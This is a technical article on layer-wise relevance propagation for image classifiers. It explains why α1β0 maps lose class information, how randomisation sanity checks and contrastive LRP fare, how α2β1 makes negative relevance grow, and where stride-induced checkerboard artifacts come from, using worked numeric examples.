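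The same thing happens with other images and networks. On Kohlbrenner and colleagues' picture of a tiger cat and a Bernese mountain dog, α1β0 marked the same areas for both classes. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) computed four maps per image on AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, one for each of the network's top three classes and one for ten classes drawn at random from its top 100. All four looked almost identical. In 2026, Gibaru and Nyiri compared the maps of the two highest-scoring classes for 50 photographs on VGG-16. Every rule they tested except LRP-0 ranked the pixels in almost the same order for both classes.

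Pixel flipping usually doesn't detect this problem. α1β0 did far better than LRP-0 when Gibaru and Nyiri blurred the most relevant patches first, but they point out that any map that covers the object scores well on such tests. If a photograph has only one object, a map that marks it will score well whichever class the map was for. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed the problem partly because the standard image collections mostly label one object per picture, and partly because it is easy to blame the network when a map looks unreasonable.

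### How the difference between two classes disappears

Under α1β0, each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in fixed fractions, none of them negative. We can collect a layer's fractions in a matrix M, whose column j lists how neuron j divides its relevance:

Mᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺

These are the positive contributions from the αβ rule, with an index j added for the neuron. If the software leaves out the biases, every column adds up to 1. Multiplying M by the relevances in one layer gives the relevances in the layer below, so the whole map is

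R = M₁M₂…M_L · v

where M₁ belongs to the layer next to the pixels and v is the starting relevance: the score at the chosen class and zero at all the others. The matrices depend on the image and the weights, but they are the same for every class. Only v changes. Whatever distinguishes a cat map from a dog map has to survive every one of these multiplications.

Suppose each layer has two neurons and the same matrix, with columns (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). A relevance of 1 starts at neuron 1 for the cat and at neuron 2 for the dog.

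| Layers passed | Cat map | Dog map | Difference at neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.50016, 0.49984 | 0.49984, 0.50016 | 0.00032 |

The difference shrinks to a fifth in each layer because the two columns overlap. Both neurons send at least 0.4 of their relevance to each neuron below, so 0.8 of the relevance is distributed the same way whichever neuron it comes from. Only the remaining 0.2 depends on the class. The total stays at exactly 1, so checking conservation would not reveal the problem.

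Columns that add up to 1 don't cause this on their own. Under LRP-0, a neuron with contributions of +3 and −1 gives its inputs shares of 1.5 and −0.5, which also add up to 1. If the columns are (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), the difference between the two classes doubles in each layer and is 32 times as large after five. The negative shares keep the maps for the two classes different, but they also produce the large values of opposite sign that make LRP-0 maps hard to read.

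Sixt and colleagues proved a general version for infinite sequences of non-negative matrices that converge to a limit in which no column is all zeros and every two columns overlap. The product of such a sequence approaches a rank-one matrix, in which every column is a multiple of a single column c. Multiplying this matrix by any starting relevance gives c times a number. Normalisation removes the size of that number, so the class can change only the sign of the displayed map.

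In their geometric picture, the columns of the first matrix are arrows that point into the region where no coordinate is negative, and together they span a cone. Multiplying by a second non-negative matrix replaces each arrow with a mixture of the old ones, so the new arrows lie inside the old cone. The cone narrows with each further matrix until it is close to a single line.

Real networks have finitely many layers, so the theorem describes a tendency but doesn't determine how closely a given network follows it. Fully connected layers meet its conditions because all their neurons share the same inputs. In a convolutional layer, neighbouring 3 × 3 windows share six of their nine positions, but windows three positions apart share none, so relevance mixes across the image more slowly. With 1 × 1 windows, it mixes only among the channels at each position. In VGG-16, relevance finishes mixing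 in the three fully connected layers. ResNet-50 has only one such layer, but its last convolutional stage has a 7 × 7 grid, which a few successive 3 × 3 convolutions can span.

Gu and colleagues had proposed a different cause. Whichever class the user picks, the same ReLU neurons are active and each max-pooling window selects the same input, so the same neurons receive relevance. This is true but doesn't explain the maps, because it also holds for LRP-0, whose maps do depend on the class. The active neurons determine where relevance can go, but not its amount or sign. Sixt and colleagues also reject the explanation.

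### Which rules converge

To measure convergence, Sixt and colleagues drew two sets of random numbers to replace the relevance in an upper layer, passed each set down through the network, and computed the cosine similarity between the two results at every layer. A similarity of 1 means that the results point in the same direction and so give the same map after normalisation. In the convolutional layers, they computed the similarity separately at each position.

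The test used 200 images on each of three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on CIFAR-10. Five random sets per image gave 1,000 paths per network. α1β0 was among the fastest methods to converge, and even on the small network the median similarity exceeded 0.999999.

Of all the methods tested, only LRP-0 and DeepLIFT did not converge; the rest, including α2β1, reached a similarity of at least 0.99. Allowing some negative shares therefore does not guarantee that class differences survive. A more extreme setting, α = 5 with β = 4, converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50. Large enough values of α and β stopped the convergence but made the maps noisy.

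DeepLIFT is a related method that explains the difference between an input's score and that of a reference input, such as a blurred copy of the image. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each influence the other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged as well. This is good evidence for their explanation, because removing one feature from a method that had worked produced the failure they predicted.

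They also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images patch by patch and equals 1 for identical images. Methods that converged had values very close to 1, while the others had values between 0.4 and 0.8.

A map that has lost class information can still be useful for some purposes. Sixt and colleagues cite brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, where researchers had used α1β0. Small local features are informative in these scans, and a scan rarely contains evidence for the disease in one region and against it in another.

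### The randomisation test

The randomisation test is another way to check whether a map depends on the upper layers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the layers cumulatively, from the output down, until no trained layer was left. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained.

They warned that a method which fails can't help explain why a model makes mistakes. To illustrate the danger, they used an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no network. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps.

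The plain gradient passed the test. Guided backprop, which sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed it. Gradient × input, which equals LRP-0 in a ReLU network, gave mixed results. After several blocks of layers were randomised, the outline of a bird was still visible in its map, and the rank correlation between the absolute values stayed well above zero. The correlation between the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Multiplying by the pixel values leaves a trace of the photograph in the map whatever the gradient is.

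Adebayo and colleagues did not test the αβ rule, but Sixt and colleagues did. On VGG-16, the SSIM between the original and new α1β0 maps stayed close to 1 even after they randomised convolutional layers. A random last layer sometimes made the class score negative, which reversed the sign of the whole map, so they also compared the inverted map and kept the higher value. They also found a bug in the earlier study's code that had kept the guided backprop maps identical for the early layers, but the bug did not cause the failure at the top of the network. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows a bird that stays recognisable in LRP maps of VGG-16 after several blocks are randomised.

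Rank-one convergence predicts this outcome. Random weights still produce non-negative fractions, so replacing the matrices at the top of the chain changes only the input to the lower matrices, which turn almost any input into the same pattern.

### Objections to the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that two kinds of test rank the methods in opposite orders. Guided backprop and several LRP variants do badly in tests that randomize the model's weights. But when the researchers replaced the most relevant patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies, these methods clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over scaled versions of the image.

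One reason is that the randomisation test favours noisy maps. The SSIM depends on the covariance between two maps, which is about zero when the maps are unrelated random numbers. Binder and colleagues proved that, among maps with non-negative covariance, zero covariance gives the lowest expected SSIM, which counts as the best result. A method that ignored the network and drew random numbers would therefore pass easily. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, so noise rather than sensitivity to the weights may explain part of their success.

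They also argue that a good map should stay partly the same. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no set of upper layers can use it, so it should be irrelevant before and after randomisation. They tested this by randomising everything above layer 12 of VGG-16. Lake surfaces, skin and grass stayed irrelevant, while the outline of a fish and the contours of fingers stayed prominent. But they used the γ rule in the convolutional layers and LRP-0 in the fully connected ones, so these maps don't show how much of α1β0's stability has the same cause.

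Strongly active neurons also tend to stay important. Suppose a random neuron has two groups of inputs, and every input in the strong group is at least ten times as active as any in the weak group. Under the paper's formula, the weak group has about a 3% chance of contributing more than the strong group if the two are equally large, and a 25% chance if the weak inputs outnumber the strong ones by 100 to 1.

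In networks with skip connections, randomising a layer may barely change the output, because much of the signal goes around it. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

The test result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that combine two objects, only one of which determines the label. Both the gradient and guided backprop passed the test on these images. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that do not modify the gradient respond to random weights. It suggests that random weights may make the network's function less smooth and the gradient noisier, which fits the objection about noise.

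Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, dispute both explanations for the stable maps. They prove that in a network with one large hidden layer of suitably random weights, methods such as α1β0 and guided backprop approximately reproduce the input image. Training does change α1β0 maps, even if the choice of class hardly does. On VGG-16, maps from random weights resembled the input, a photograph of a bird, while maps from trained weights kept the bird's edges but lost background such as leaves and branches.

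In the first of two experiments relevant to the dispute, Zheng and colleagues deleted most of the weights in the top layers instead of randomising them, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs in a fully connected layer. The maps then lost much of their content, which they take as evidence against the rank-one account. But the theorem excludes columns of zeros and columns without overlap, and deleting nearly all the weights can create both. The experiment therefore shows where convergence stops and doesn't contradict the theorem.

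In the second experiment, they started the relevance from either the most active 10% of a layer's neurons or the least active 10% that were still active. The maps differed when the relevance started in layers near the pixels, but not when it started in higher layers. Rank-one convergence predicts this result, since any starting relevance should lead to the same map. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that strong activations keep the maps stable.

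Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) offer a further explanation in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*. They prove that, for a starting relevance of 1, α1β0 values stay between 0 and 1 in every layer, however large the weights are. The corresponding limit for the gradient grows with the weights of every layer. They say this explains why LRP responds so little to randomisation. The bound explains why the map's overall size stays stable, but it can't alone explain why the pattern stays the same, because two completely different maps, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), can both satisfy it.

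The objections weaken the randomisation test as a way of ranking methods, which is all Binder, Weber and colleagues claim. They accept it as a yes-or-no check of whether random weights affect a map at all. The objections don't apply to the evidence on class sensitivity, because switching from cat to dog doesn't change the weights. The two maps can legitimately overlap to some extent, since a blank wall should be irrelevant to both animals. But an SSIM near 1 means the maps are almost identical, so they can reflect very little of what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

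LRP-0 maps change with the class, but that alone doesn't make LRP-0 the better rule, because noise can also make a map change. In Kohlbrenner and colleagues' LRP-0 maps, the individual values differed between the cat and the dog, but the marked areas looked much the same.

### Contrastive LRP

One remedy, which Gu and colleagues called contrastive LRP, is to subtract what the classes have in common. It computes an α1β0 map for the chosen class, say "zebra", and a second map for "non-zebra", then subtracts the second from the first and sets negative results to zero.

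The second map has two versions. One version spreads the zebra score evenly over all the other classes. The other reverses the sign of the zebra neuron's weights, so the neuron's relevance goes to the inputs that had lowered the zebra score. The first and second maps start with the same total relevance, and α1β0 conserves it, so they need no rescaling before the subtraction.

In the two-neuron example, subtracting the dog map from the cat map after five layers leaves 0.00032 and −0.00032. Setting the negative value to zero and scaling the positive one gives a contrastive map of 1 and 0. This map correctly shows which neuron favours the cat, but it makes a slight preference look absolute. Scaling multiplies the difference by more than a thousand, along with any rounding error or other small discrepancy between the maps.

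Gu and colleagues tried the method on photographs of zebras and elephants. The ordinary maps showed both animals for either class, while the contrastive maps showed only the animal of the chosen class, even in mixed herds. On many other images, the contrastive maps always differed between classes, but the areas they marked did not always make sense for the class.

Their numerical test was less clear-cut. For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they found the most relevant pixel for the correct class and covered the 9 × 9 patch around it with average values. They then measured how much the class neuron's activation fell.

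| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backprop | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| α1β0 | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

The contrastive versions improved on α1β0 by at least 25% on AlexNet, but by only 4 to 5% on VGG-16. Guided backprop did best on VGG-16, although its maps hardly depend on the class. Most of these photographs have one main object, so a map can score well just by finding it, as with pixel flipping.

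Better evidence comes from neurons inside the network. Gu and colleagues chose eight neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 while it classified a picture of a toyshop. The ordinary maps for the eight neurons were almost identical, but the contrastive maps highlighted different toys for different neurons, including a lion, a gorilla and a panda. When the researchers covered the highest-scoring patch in a neuron's contrastive map, that neuron's activation often fell more than any of the others. The contrastive maps therefore showed real differences between the neurons that were missing from the ordinary maps.

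Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction does not stop the convergence. When two maps with the same total pass through many layers, their difference shrinks, and the part that shrinks most slowly makes up a growing share of what remains. In a deep enough network, the contrastive maps for many classes could therefore come to share a few patterns. The other common remedy, using the ε rule in the upper layers, keeps more class information from the start.

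Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested several convolutional architectures and found that many popular explanation methods, not just those based on LRP, give nearly identical maps for different labels. Their remedy is a contrastive method that isolates the features only the predicted class relies on.

Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019) point out in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* that subtraction can create misleading patterns of its own. Suppose neuron A gets 60% of the zebra's relevance and neuron B gets 40%. If A also gets 80% of the relevance for the other classes and B gets none, subtraction leaves A with −0.2 and B with 0.4. The neuron most important to the zebra now counts as evidence against it, and the map highlights the pixels that feed into B.

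Spreading the score evenly also ignores which other classes are in the picture. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an elephant standing next to the zebra gets 1/999 of the subtraction, the same as a class with no trace in the picture. Contrastive LRP also has trouble with large groups of similar classes. ImageNet has about 60 kinds of bird, and Iwana and colleagues found that the method had more difficulty with a water ouzel.

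They proposed weighting each class by its probability instead. If the network gives the zebra a probability p and another class a probability q, the zebra starts with a relevance of p(1 − p) and the other class with −pq. With probabilities of 0.6 for the zebra, 0.3 for the elephant and 0.1 for everything else, the starting values are 0.24, −0.18 and −0.06, so the elephant now accounts for three quarters of the subtraction.

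To test whether the maps depend on the class, Iwana and colleagues repeated the patch test for the second most probable class, often a less prominent object. Covering the patch that ordinary LRP ranked highest made this class more probable, and so did covering a random patch. They infer that the top-ranked patch usually lay on the main object. Covering the patch ranked highest by their own method lowered the probability most, followed by the patch from contrastive LRP.

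A stronger subtraction also removes more of the evidence that classes share. In the map for "spider web", the spider had almost disappeared. A spider is presumably good evidence for a web, but even better evidence for the class "spider". The spider's absence is reasonable in a map of why the network chose "web" over "spider", but misleading in a map of what raised the score for "web". The method also did poorly when the target filled the picture, and when it was a minor part of the scene, such as chocolate sauce on a dish, because the relevance subtracted for the other classes then outweighed the target's own.

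## Negative relevance that grows with depth: α = 2, β = 1

The α1β0 rule gives no relevance to inputs that lower a neuron's sum. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that a map with only positive relevance requires assuming that the model found no contradictory evidence. The α2β1 setting drops this assumption. Inputs that raise a neuron's sum share twice its relevance, and inputs that lower it share −1 times its relevance.

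At first, researchers chose α and β by how good the maps looked. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) still uses α2β1 as its default, to show both support and opposition.

### Why the maps look sharper

Montavon and colleagues compared LRP with deep Taylor decomposition, which uses α1β0 in the hidden layers and a separate rule for the pixels. Judging by eye, they found that the LRP maps from both the αβ rule and the ε rule were sharper, with very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. They left explaining this to future work.

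In *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) used brain scans to detect Alzheimer's disease. They suggest that under the αβ rule with β above zero, a damaged area loses relevance when it lies next to healthy tissue, because some neurons take in both and the healthy tissue inhibits them.

Pixels can drop out of the map. Suppose, for example, that two neurons each have a relevance of 1. Pixels A and B raise the first neuron's sum equally, and D lowers it. C raises the second neuron's sum, and B lowers it.

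| Pixel | α1β0 | α2β1 | α2β1, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

Under α2β1, B disappears and D shows up as evidence against the class. B's disappearance is reasonable if B hindered the second neuron about as much as it helped the first. But because the αβ rule ignores how small the negative contributions are, B would disappear even if it had barely affected the second neuron. Some of the map's sharpness can therefore come from the rule rather than the network.

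### How +1 becomes +5 and −4

Start with a neuron that has a relevance of 1 and contributions of both signs. After one layer, its inputs hold +2 and −1.

In the next layer, the +2 turns into +4 and −2. The −1 turns into −2 for the inputs that raised that neuron's sum and +1 for those that lowered it. The +1 is positive because those inputs weakened a neuron that was itself lowering the score. Together, these give the second layer +5 and −4. The signed total is still 1, but the absolute total has grown from 1 to 3 to 9.

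The same calculation works for any β. Let P be the total positive relevance in a layer and N the size of the total negative relevance. If nothing cancels, the layer below has

P′ = (1 + β)P + βN

N′ = βP + (1 + β)N

Subtracting the second line from the first gives P − N, so the signed total doesn't change. Adding them gives (1 + 2β)(P + N), so the absolute total grows by a factor of 1 + 2β per layer. Starting from a relevance of 1, after t layers

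P = ((1 + 2β)ᵗ + 1) / 2 and N = ((1 + 2β)ᵗ − 1) / 2

*Playing the Network Backward* describes the αβ rule as a game in which two players trace paths from the output back to the input. Each time a path crosses a negative weight, the turn passes to the other player. A pixel's relevance is the score multiplied by the difference between the weight of the paths that arrive on one player's turn and the weight of those that arrive on the other's. The map shows only this difference, so a pixel can look irrelevant even when both path weights are large.

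Because of this cancellation, +5 and −4 are upper limits. Suppose two neurons have relevances of +2 and −1 and share two inputs, X and Y. If X raises both sums and Y lowers both, X gets 4 − 2 = 2 and Y gets −2 + 1 = −1, so the relevance hasn't grown. If X raises the first sum and lowers the second, while Y does the opposite, X gets 4 + 1 = 5 and Y gets −2 − 2 = −4. The growth depends on how often inputs have opposite effects like this.

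Scaling the map for display removes growth shared by all pixels but doesn't change the balance of signs. If positive and negative relevance don't cancel, negative relevance makes up 33% of the absolute total after one layer, 44% after two and 48% after three, so the map approaches an even mixture of red and blue however strongly the evidence favoured the class.

### When the signed total is not 1

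The signed total stays at 1 only if every neuron has contributions of both signs. Common software adds a small constant to each denominator, so under α2β1 a neuron with only positive contributions passes on twice its relevance, and three such neurons in a row turn a relevance of 1 into 8.

In a pooling layer that averages ReLU outputs, no contribution is negative, so every neuron passes on twice its relevance if the software applies α2β1 there. This does not change the displayed map, because scaling the map for display removes a factor that applies to the whole layer. The doubling distorts the map when it affects only some neurons. If two neurons each have a relevance of 1, and one has contributions of both signs while the other has only positive ones, the first passes on a total of 1 and the second a total of 2. Their shares change from one half each to one third and two thirds.

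Biases also change the total. Montavon and colleagues and *Playing the Network Backward* both include a negative bias in the negative denominator. Suppose a neuron has contributions of +3 and −0.01 and a bias of −1. The negative input then gets about −0.01 instead of −1, and the other −0.99 goes to the bias. This describes the input's effect far better, but the two inputs' relevance now adds up to 1.99 instead of 1.

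A larger constant in the denominators has a similar effect. *Playing the Network Backward* uses 0.5 by default. Without the bias, the same two inputs would get about 1.71 and −0.02.

The signs of an entire map can also be wrong when LRP starts from a negative class score. Suppose the output neuron has contributions of +1 and −3, so its score is −2. LRP-0 gives relevances of +1 and −3, because the negative score and the negative sum in the denominator cancel. Under α2β1, the denominators don't carry the sign of the sum, so the input that raised the score gets 2 × (−2) = −4 and the input that lowered it gets +2. Starting from +1 instead of the score gives them +2 and −1, which restores the correct signs.

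### The 2025 bounds

In their 2025 paper on value bounds, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan prove limits for β above zero as well as for α1β0. They start from non-negative output weights that add up to 1, which rules out the reversed signs above. After t layers, the positive relevances add up to at most

2ᵗ⁻¹(1 + β)ᵗ

and the negative ones to at least

−2ᵗ⁻¹β(1 + β)ᵗ⁻¹

The table compares these bounds with the elementary count from the previous formulas, for α2β1.

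| Layers | Count, positive | Count, negative | Bound, positive | Bound, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 5 | −4 | 8 | −4 |
| 3 | 14 | −13 | 32 | −16 |
| 5 | 122 | −121 | 512 | −256 |
| 16 | 21,523,361 | −21,523,360 | 2,147,483,648 | −1,073,741,824 |

The count is also a valid upper limit, because cancellation can only reduce the totals. The proof uses the same layer-to-layer step as the count. For two layers of α2β1, it gets 4 + 1 = 5, then replaces the 1 with 4 to simplify the formula. This loosens the limit from 5 to 8, and the loss accumulates with depth.

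The relative gap is largest for small β. At β = 0.1, the count gives a maximum positive total of about 9.7 after 16 layers, while the published bound gives about 150,000. As β approaches 0, the published bound for 16 layers approaches 32,768, even though the values cannot exceed 1 at β = 0. Binder and colleagues treat β = 0 as a separate case, so their formulas jump there. The count falls smoothly to 1, so a very small β is much safer than the published bound implies.

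As with α1β0, none of these limits depends on the size of the weights. But the values in an actual map can be far smaller than the limits allow. For example, the positive values can add up to 2 when the bound is two billion. A higher bound for one rule also doesn't mean that its maps are worse.

A separate experiment in the paper, on how quickly averaged maps stabilize, gives a rough idea of the real size. The researchers altered each of 1,000 photographs many times, averaged the maps in two separate groups, and measured the distance between the two averages without rescaling them. They report the ratio of the gradient's distance to the distance for each β. Dividing these ratios gives a typical distance for β = 1 that is about 3 times that for β = 0 on EfficientNetV2-S, 6 times on ResNet-50 and 7 times on SwinV2-T, an image transformer.

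If the absolute total had tripled at each of 50 layers, it would have grown by a factor of about 7 × 10²³. Growth that large would almost certainly have shown up in the distance between averages, even though that distance is not the same as the size of a map. Most of the possible growth therefore seems to cancel in these networks.

### Pixel flipping with large β and small γ

In the supplement to their CVPR 2026 paper, Binder and colleagues report pixel-flipping results for the same three networks, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. The results got worse on all three when β was too high or γ too low.

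Setting γ too low or β too high produces more negative relevance, because both move the rules away from α1β0. A low γ moves towards LRP-0, while a high β enlarges the positive and negative shares by fixed factors.

A low γ can also bring back division by a small number. Let p be the sum of a neuron's positive contributions and n the size of its negative ones. The γ rule's denominator is (1 + γ)p − n. In a ReLU network without biases, p is greater than n for every active neuron, so the denominator stays well above zero. But many transformer layers have no ReLU after them, and a neuron there can pass on relevance even when its sum is negative. With p = 0.1 and n = 1.1, the denominator is 0 at γ = 10 and 99 at γ = 1,000.

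Binder and colleagues rule this out in their bounds for the γ rule by requiring n to be smaller than √γ times p. In the example, n is 11 times p, so γ must be above 121. This fits their SwinV2-T maps for a photograph of a tricycle, where they call γ = 10 too low and γ = 1,000 appropriate. They also show a variant that tunes γ automatically.

These comparisons are between suitable and extreme values of β, so they give evidence against the extremes but don't identify the best value. They also don't show that β = 0 is best, because pixel flipping hardly penalises a map for ignoring the class, which is the main weakness of α1β0.

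*Playing the Network Backward* compares α2β1 with other methods on another image transformer, ViT-B/16, using 565 test photographs with outlined objects. On its localisation measure, α2β1 with a constant of 0.5 in the denominators scored 0.509, against 0.644 for the γ rule and 0.411 for the gradient. The γ rule also did better at pixel flipping. But the researchers had chosen γ for good localisation on a separate set of images, while α2β1 was a fixed reference setting.

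α2β1 was the more robust of the two. On a measure of how much a map changes when the input changes slightly, it scored 0.166, while the γ rule scored 0.300 (lower is better). Its negative relevance is thus unlike that of LRP-0, which can change abruptly when a neuron switches on or off. Robustness has a less welcome side, though. When the researchers replaced all of ViT-B/16's weights with random ones, the α2β1 map kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original, the highest of any method they tested. Adding negative relevance doesn't ensure that a map depends strongly on what the network learned, just as it didn't stop the convergence that Sixt and colleagues found.

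### CaffeNet, GoogLeNet and handwritten digits

Observations by Montavon and colleagues in 2015 suggested that no single β suits every network. With α2β1, they got good maps on CaffeNet, but the maps on GoogLeNet tended to be too sparse. On networks trained on MNIST, the same setting tended to produce a lot of negative relevance. Deep Taylor maps looked similar in all these cases.

The comparison between GoogLeNet and CaffeNet was by eye, and the networks differ in architecture as well as depth, so it can't isolate the effect of depth. Depth could still contribute, since GoogLeNet has many more layers and each additional layer gives positive and negative relevance another chance to cancel. This could leave only a few pixels standing out.

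Depth doesn't explain the negative relevance in the MNIST digit maps, because those networks had only one or two stages of feature detection and pooling, whereas CaffeNet has eight layers with weights. A single layer of α2β1 is enough to make a third of the absolute relevance negative if nothing cancels, and how much of it remains visible depends on which pixels receive it.

In the digit experiments, a network had to detect one digit in an image that also contained a distracting digit. Depending on the parameters, the LRP maps had leftover relevance on the distracting digit or negative relevance in the black areas. Since a pixel with value zero gets no relevance, the negative relevance in black areas depends on how the images were encoded as well as on β.

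### Varying β on brain scans

Böhle and colleagues used a single network to make maps of the evidence for Alzheimer's disease with β = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They used 969 magnetic resonance scans of 193 people with Alzheimer's disease and 151 healthy people. The network had four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and it classified about 88% of the test scans correctly.

The average maps looked similar at β = 0, 0.5 and 1 but became sparser as β rose. The ten highest-ranked brain regions at each setting were compared to check whether the same parts of the brain stayed important. The lists overlapped most when regions were ranked by total relevance, and somewhat less when the total was divided by the region's size.

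The ranking was much less stable for a third measure, the ratio of a region's relevance to its average in healthy people. Böhle and colleagues think sparseness is the cause. At higher β, some regions have almost no relevance in healthy people, and dividing by such a small average introduces a second artifact, in the statistics computed from the maps. For example, if a patient's relevance in a region stays at 2 while the healthy average falls from 1 to 0.1, the ratio rises from 2 to 20.

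They also checked the maps against the size of the hippocampus, a brain region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. If the network uses this shrinkage, patients with a smaller hippocampus should have more relevance there, so size and relevance should be negatively correlated. The table lists their results for correctly classified patients alongside the largest possible growth over the network's six layers, according to the elementary count.

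| β | Growth per layer, at most | Growth over six layers, at most | Correlation with hippocampal volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.560 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 11 | −0.562 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 64 | −0.525 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 244 | −0.457 |
| 1 | 3 | 729 | −0.361 |

The correlation barely changes up to β = 0.5 and then weakens. Böhle and colleagues take this as support for values close to zero, and they used β = 0 for their main analysis. They had expected low values to work better because early Alzheimer's disease can affect small areas surrounded by healthy tissue, and a higher β might erase those areas from the map.

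The correlation is useful because it compares the maps with an independent measurement, but it is indirect evidence about the rule. The network may also rely on signs of disease other than hippocampal size, and a map that includes evidence against the disease shows something slightly different from one that leaves it out. A weaker correlation could reflect either this difference or a distortion caused by β.

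*Patch individual filter layers in CNNs to harness the spatial homogeneity*, a later study of brain scans by three of the same researchers, reports instead that a larger value, β = 4, worked well in practice. At this setting, the total absolute relevance can grow ninefold in every layer.

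## Checkerboards and grids from strides, pooling and shortcuts

A relevance map can show a fine grid of bright and dark pixels that repeats every two or four positions, even when the image has no regular pattern, as in a photograph of a blank wall. The grid comes from the network layers that shrink the image. It doesn't depend on negative relevance, so even α1β0 can produce it.

Networks shrink images by pooling or by strided convolution, in which the window moves two or more pixels at a time. VGG-16 uses only max pooling. ResNets have one max-pooling layer near the input and otherwise use strided convolutions.

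### How a stride covers pixels unequally

When a 3×3 kernel moves with a stride of 2, neighbouring windows along a row overlap by one pixel, so the pixels in the row lie alternately in two windows and in one. The same happens down the columns. The number of windows containing a pixel is the product of its row and column counts, so a quarter of the pixels lie in four windows, half lie in two, and a quarter lie in one.

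| Kernel, with stride 2 | Windows per pixel | Ratio of most to least |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3×3 | 1, 2 or 4 | 4 |
| 7×7 (first layer of a ResNet) | 9, 12 or 16 | 1.8 |
| 1×1 (ResNet shortcut) | 0 or 1 | no limit |

In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) studied networks that generate images, where each point of a small grid contributes to a square on a larger one. They give the general condition that these squares cover the larger grid unevenly whenever the kernel's width is not a multiple of the stride. The backward pass through a strided convolution spreads values in the same way, so gradients can show the same checkerboards, and relevance is passed back through the same connections.

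The grid appears even when relevance is spread evenly. Suppose every neuron above a 3×3 convolution with stride 2 has a relevance of 9, and the flat rule gives 1 to each of its nine inputs. The total is conserved, but each input ends up with 1, 2 or 4 depending only on its position, not on the image or the weights.

With two such layers in a row, the values along one dimension repeat as 3, 2, 3, 1. In two dimensions they range from 1 to 9, and the pattern repeats every four pixels instead of every two. Layers with a stride of 1 reduce this unevenness. If a 3×3 convolution with stride 1 lies below a single strided one and also spreads relevance evenly, the ratio of the largest value to the smallest falls from 4 to about 1.6.

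A ResNet begins with a 7×7 convolution followed by 3×3 max pooling, both with a stride of 2. If both layers spread relevance evenly, the pooling layer alone produces a ratio of 4 between the highest and lowest relevance, and the wide convolution below it reduces this to 2.25. The grid may be much fainter at the pixels than in a map of a hidden layer.

### Kernel weights of mixed sign

A grid can appear even when the kernel's windows cover every pixel equally often. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give a minimal example, a 16×16 image in which every pixel is 1 and a 2×2 kernel with three weights of +1 and one of −1. With a stride of 2, each pixel lies in exactly one window, but the gradient of the summed outputs is +1 at three pixels in each window and −1 at the fourth.

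Since every pixel is 1, gradient × input gives the same map, and so does LRP-0. Other rules change the grid's contrast. The table shows how each rule divides a relevance of 1 within one window.

| Rule | Each pixel with weight +1 | Pixel with weight −1 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| γ rule, γ = 1 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| α1β0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| α2β1 | 0.67 | −1.00 |
| Flat rule | 0.25 | 0.25 |

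After normalisation, the ε rule's grid looks the same as LRP-0's. α1β0 leaves a hole at every fourth pixel, and α2β1 gives the strongest contrast. Only the flat rule produces an even map here, because it ignores the weights.

A real layer has dozens of kernels, and their patterns could in principle cancel. Odena and colleagues argue that requiring this cancellation would severely restrict which kernels a network can learn, and that networks rarely avoid the pattern completely.

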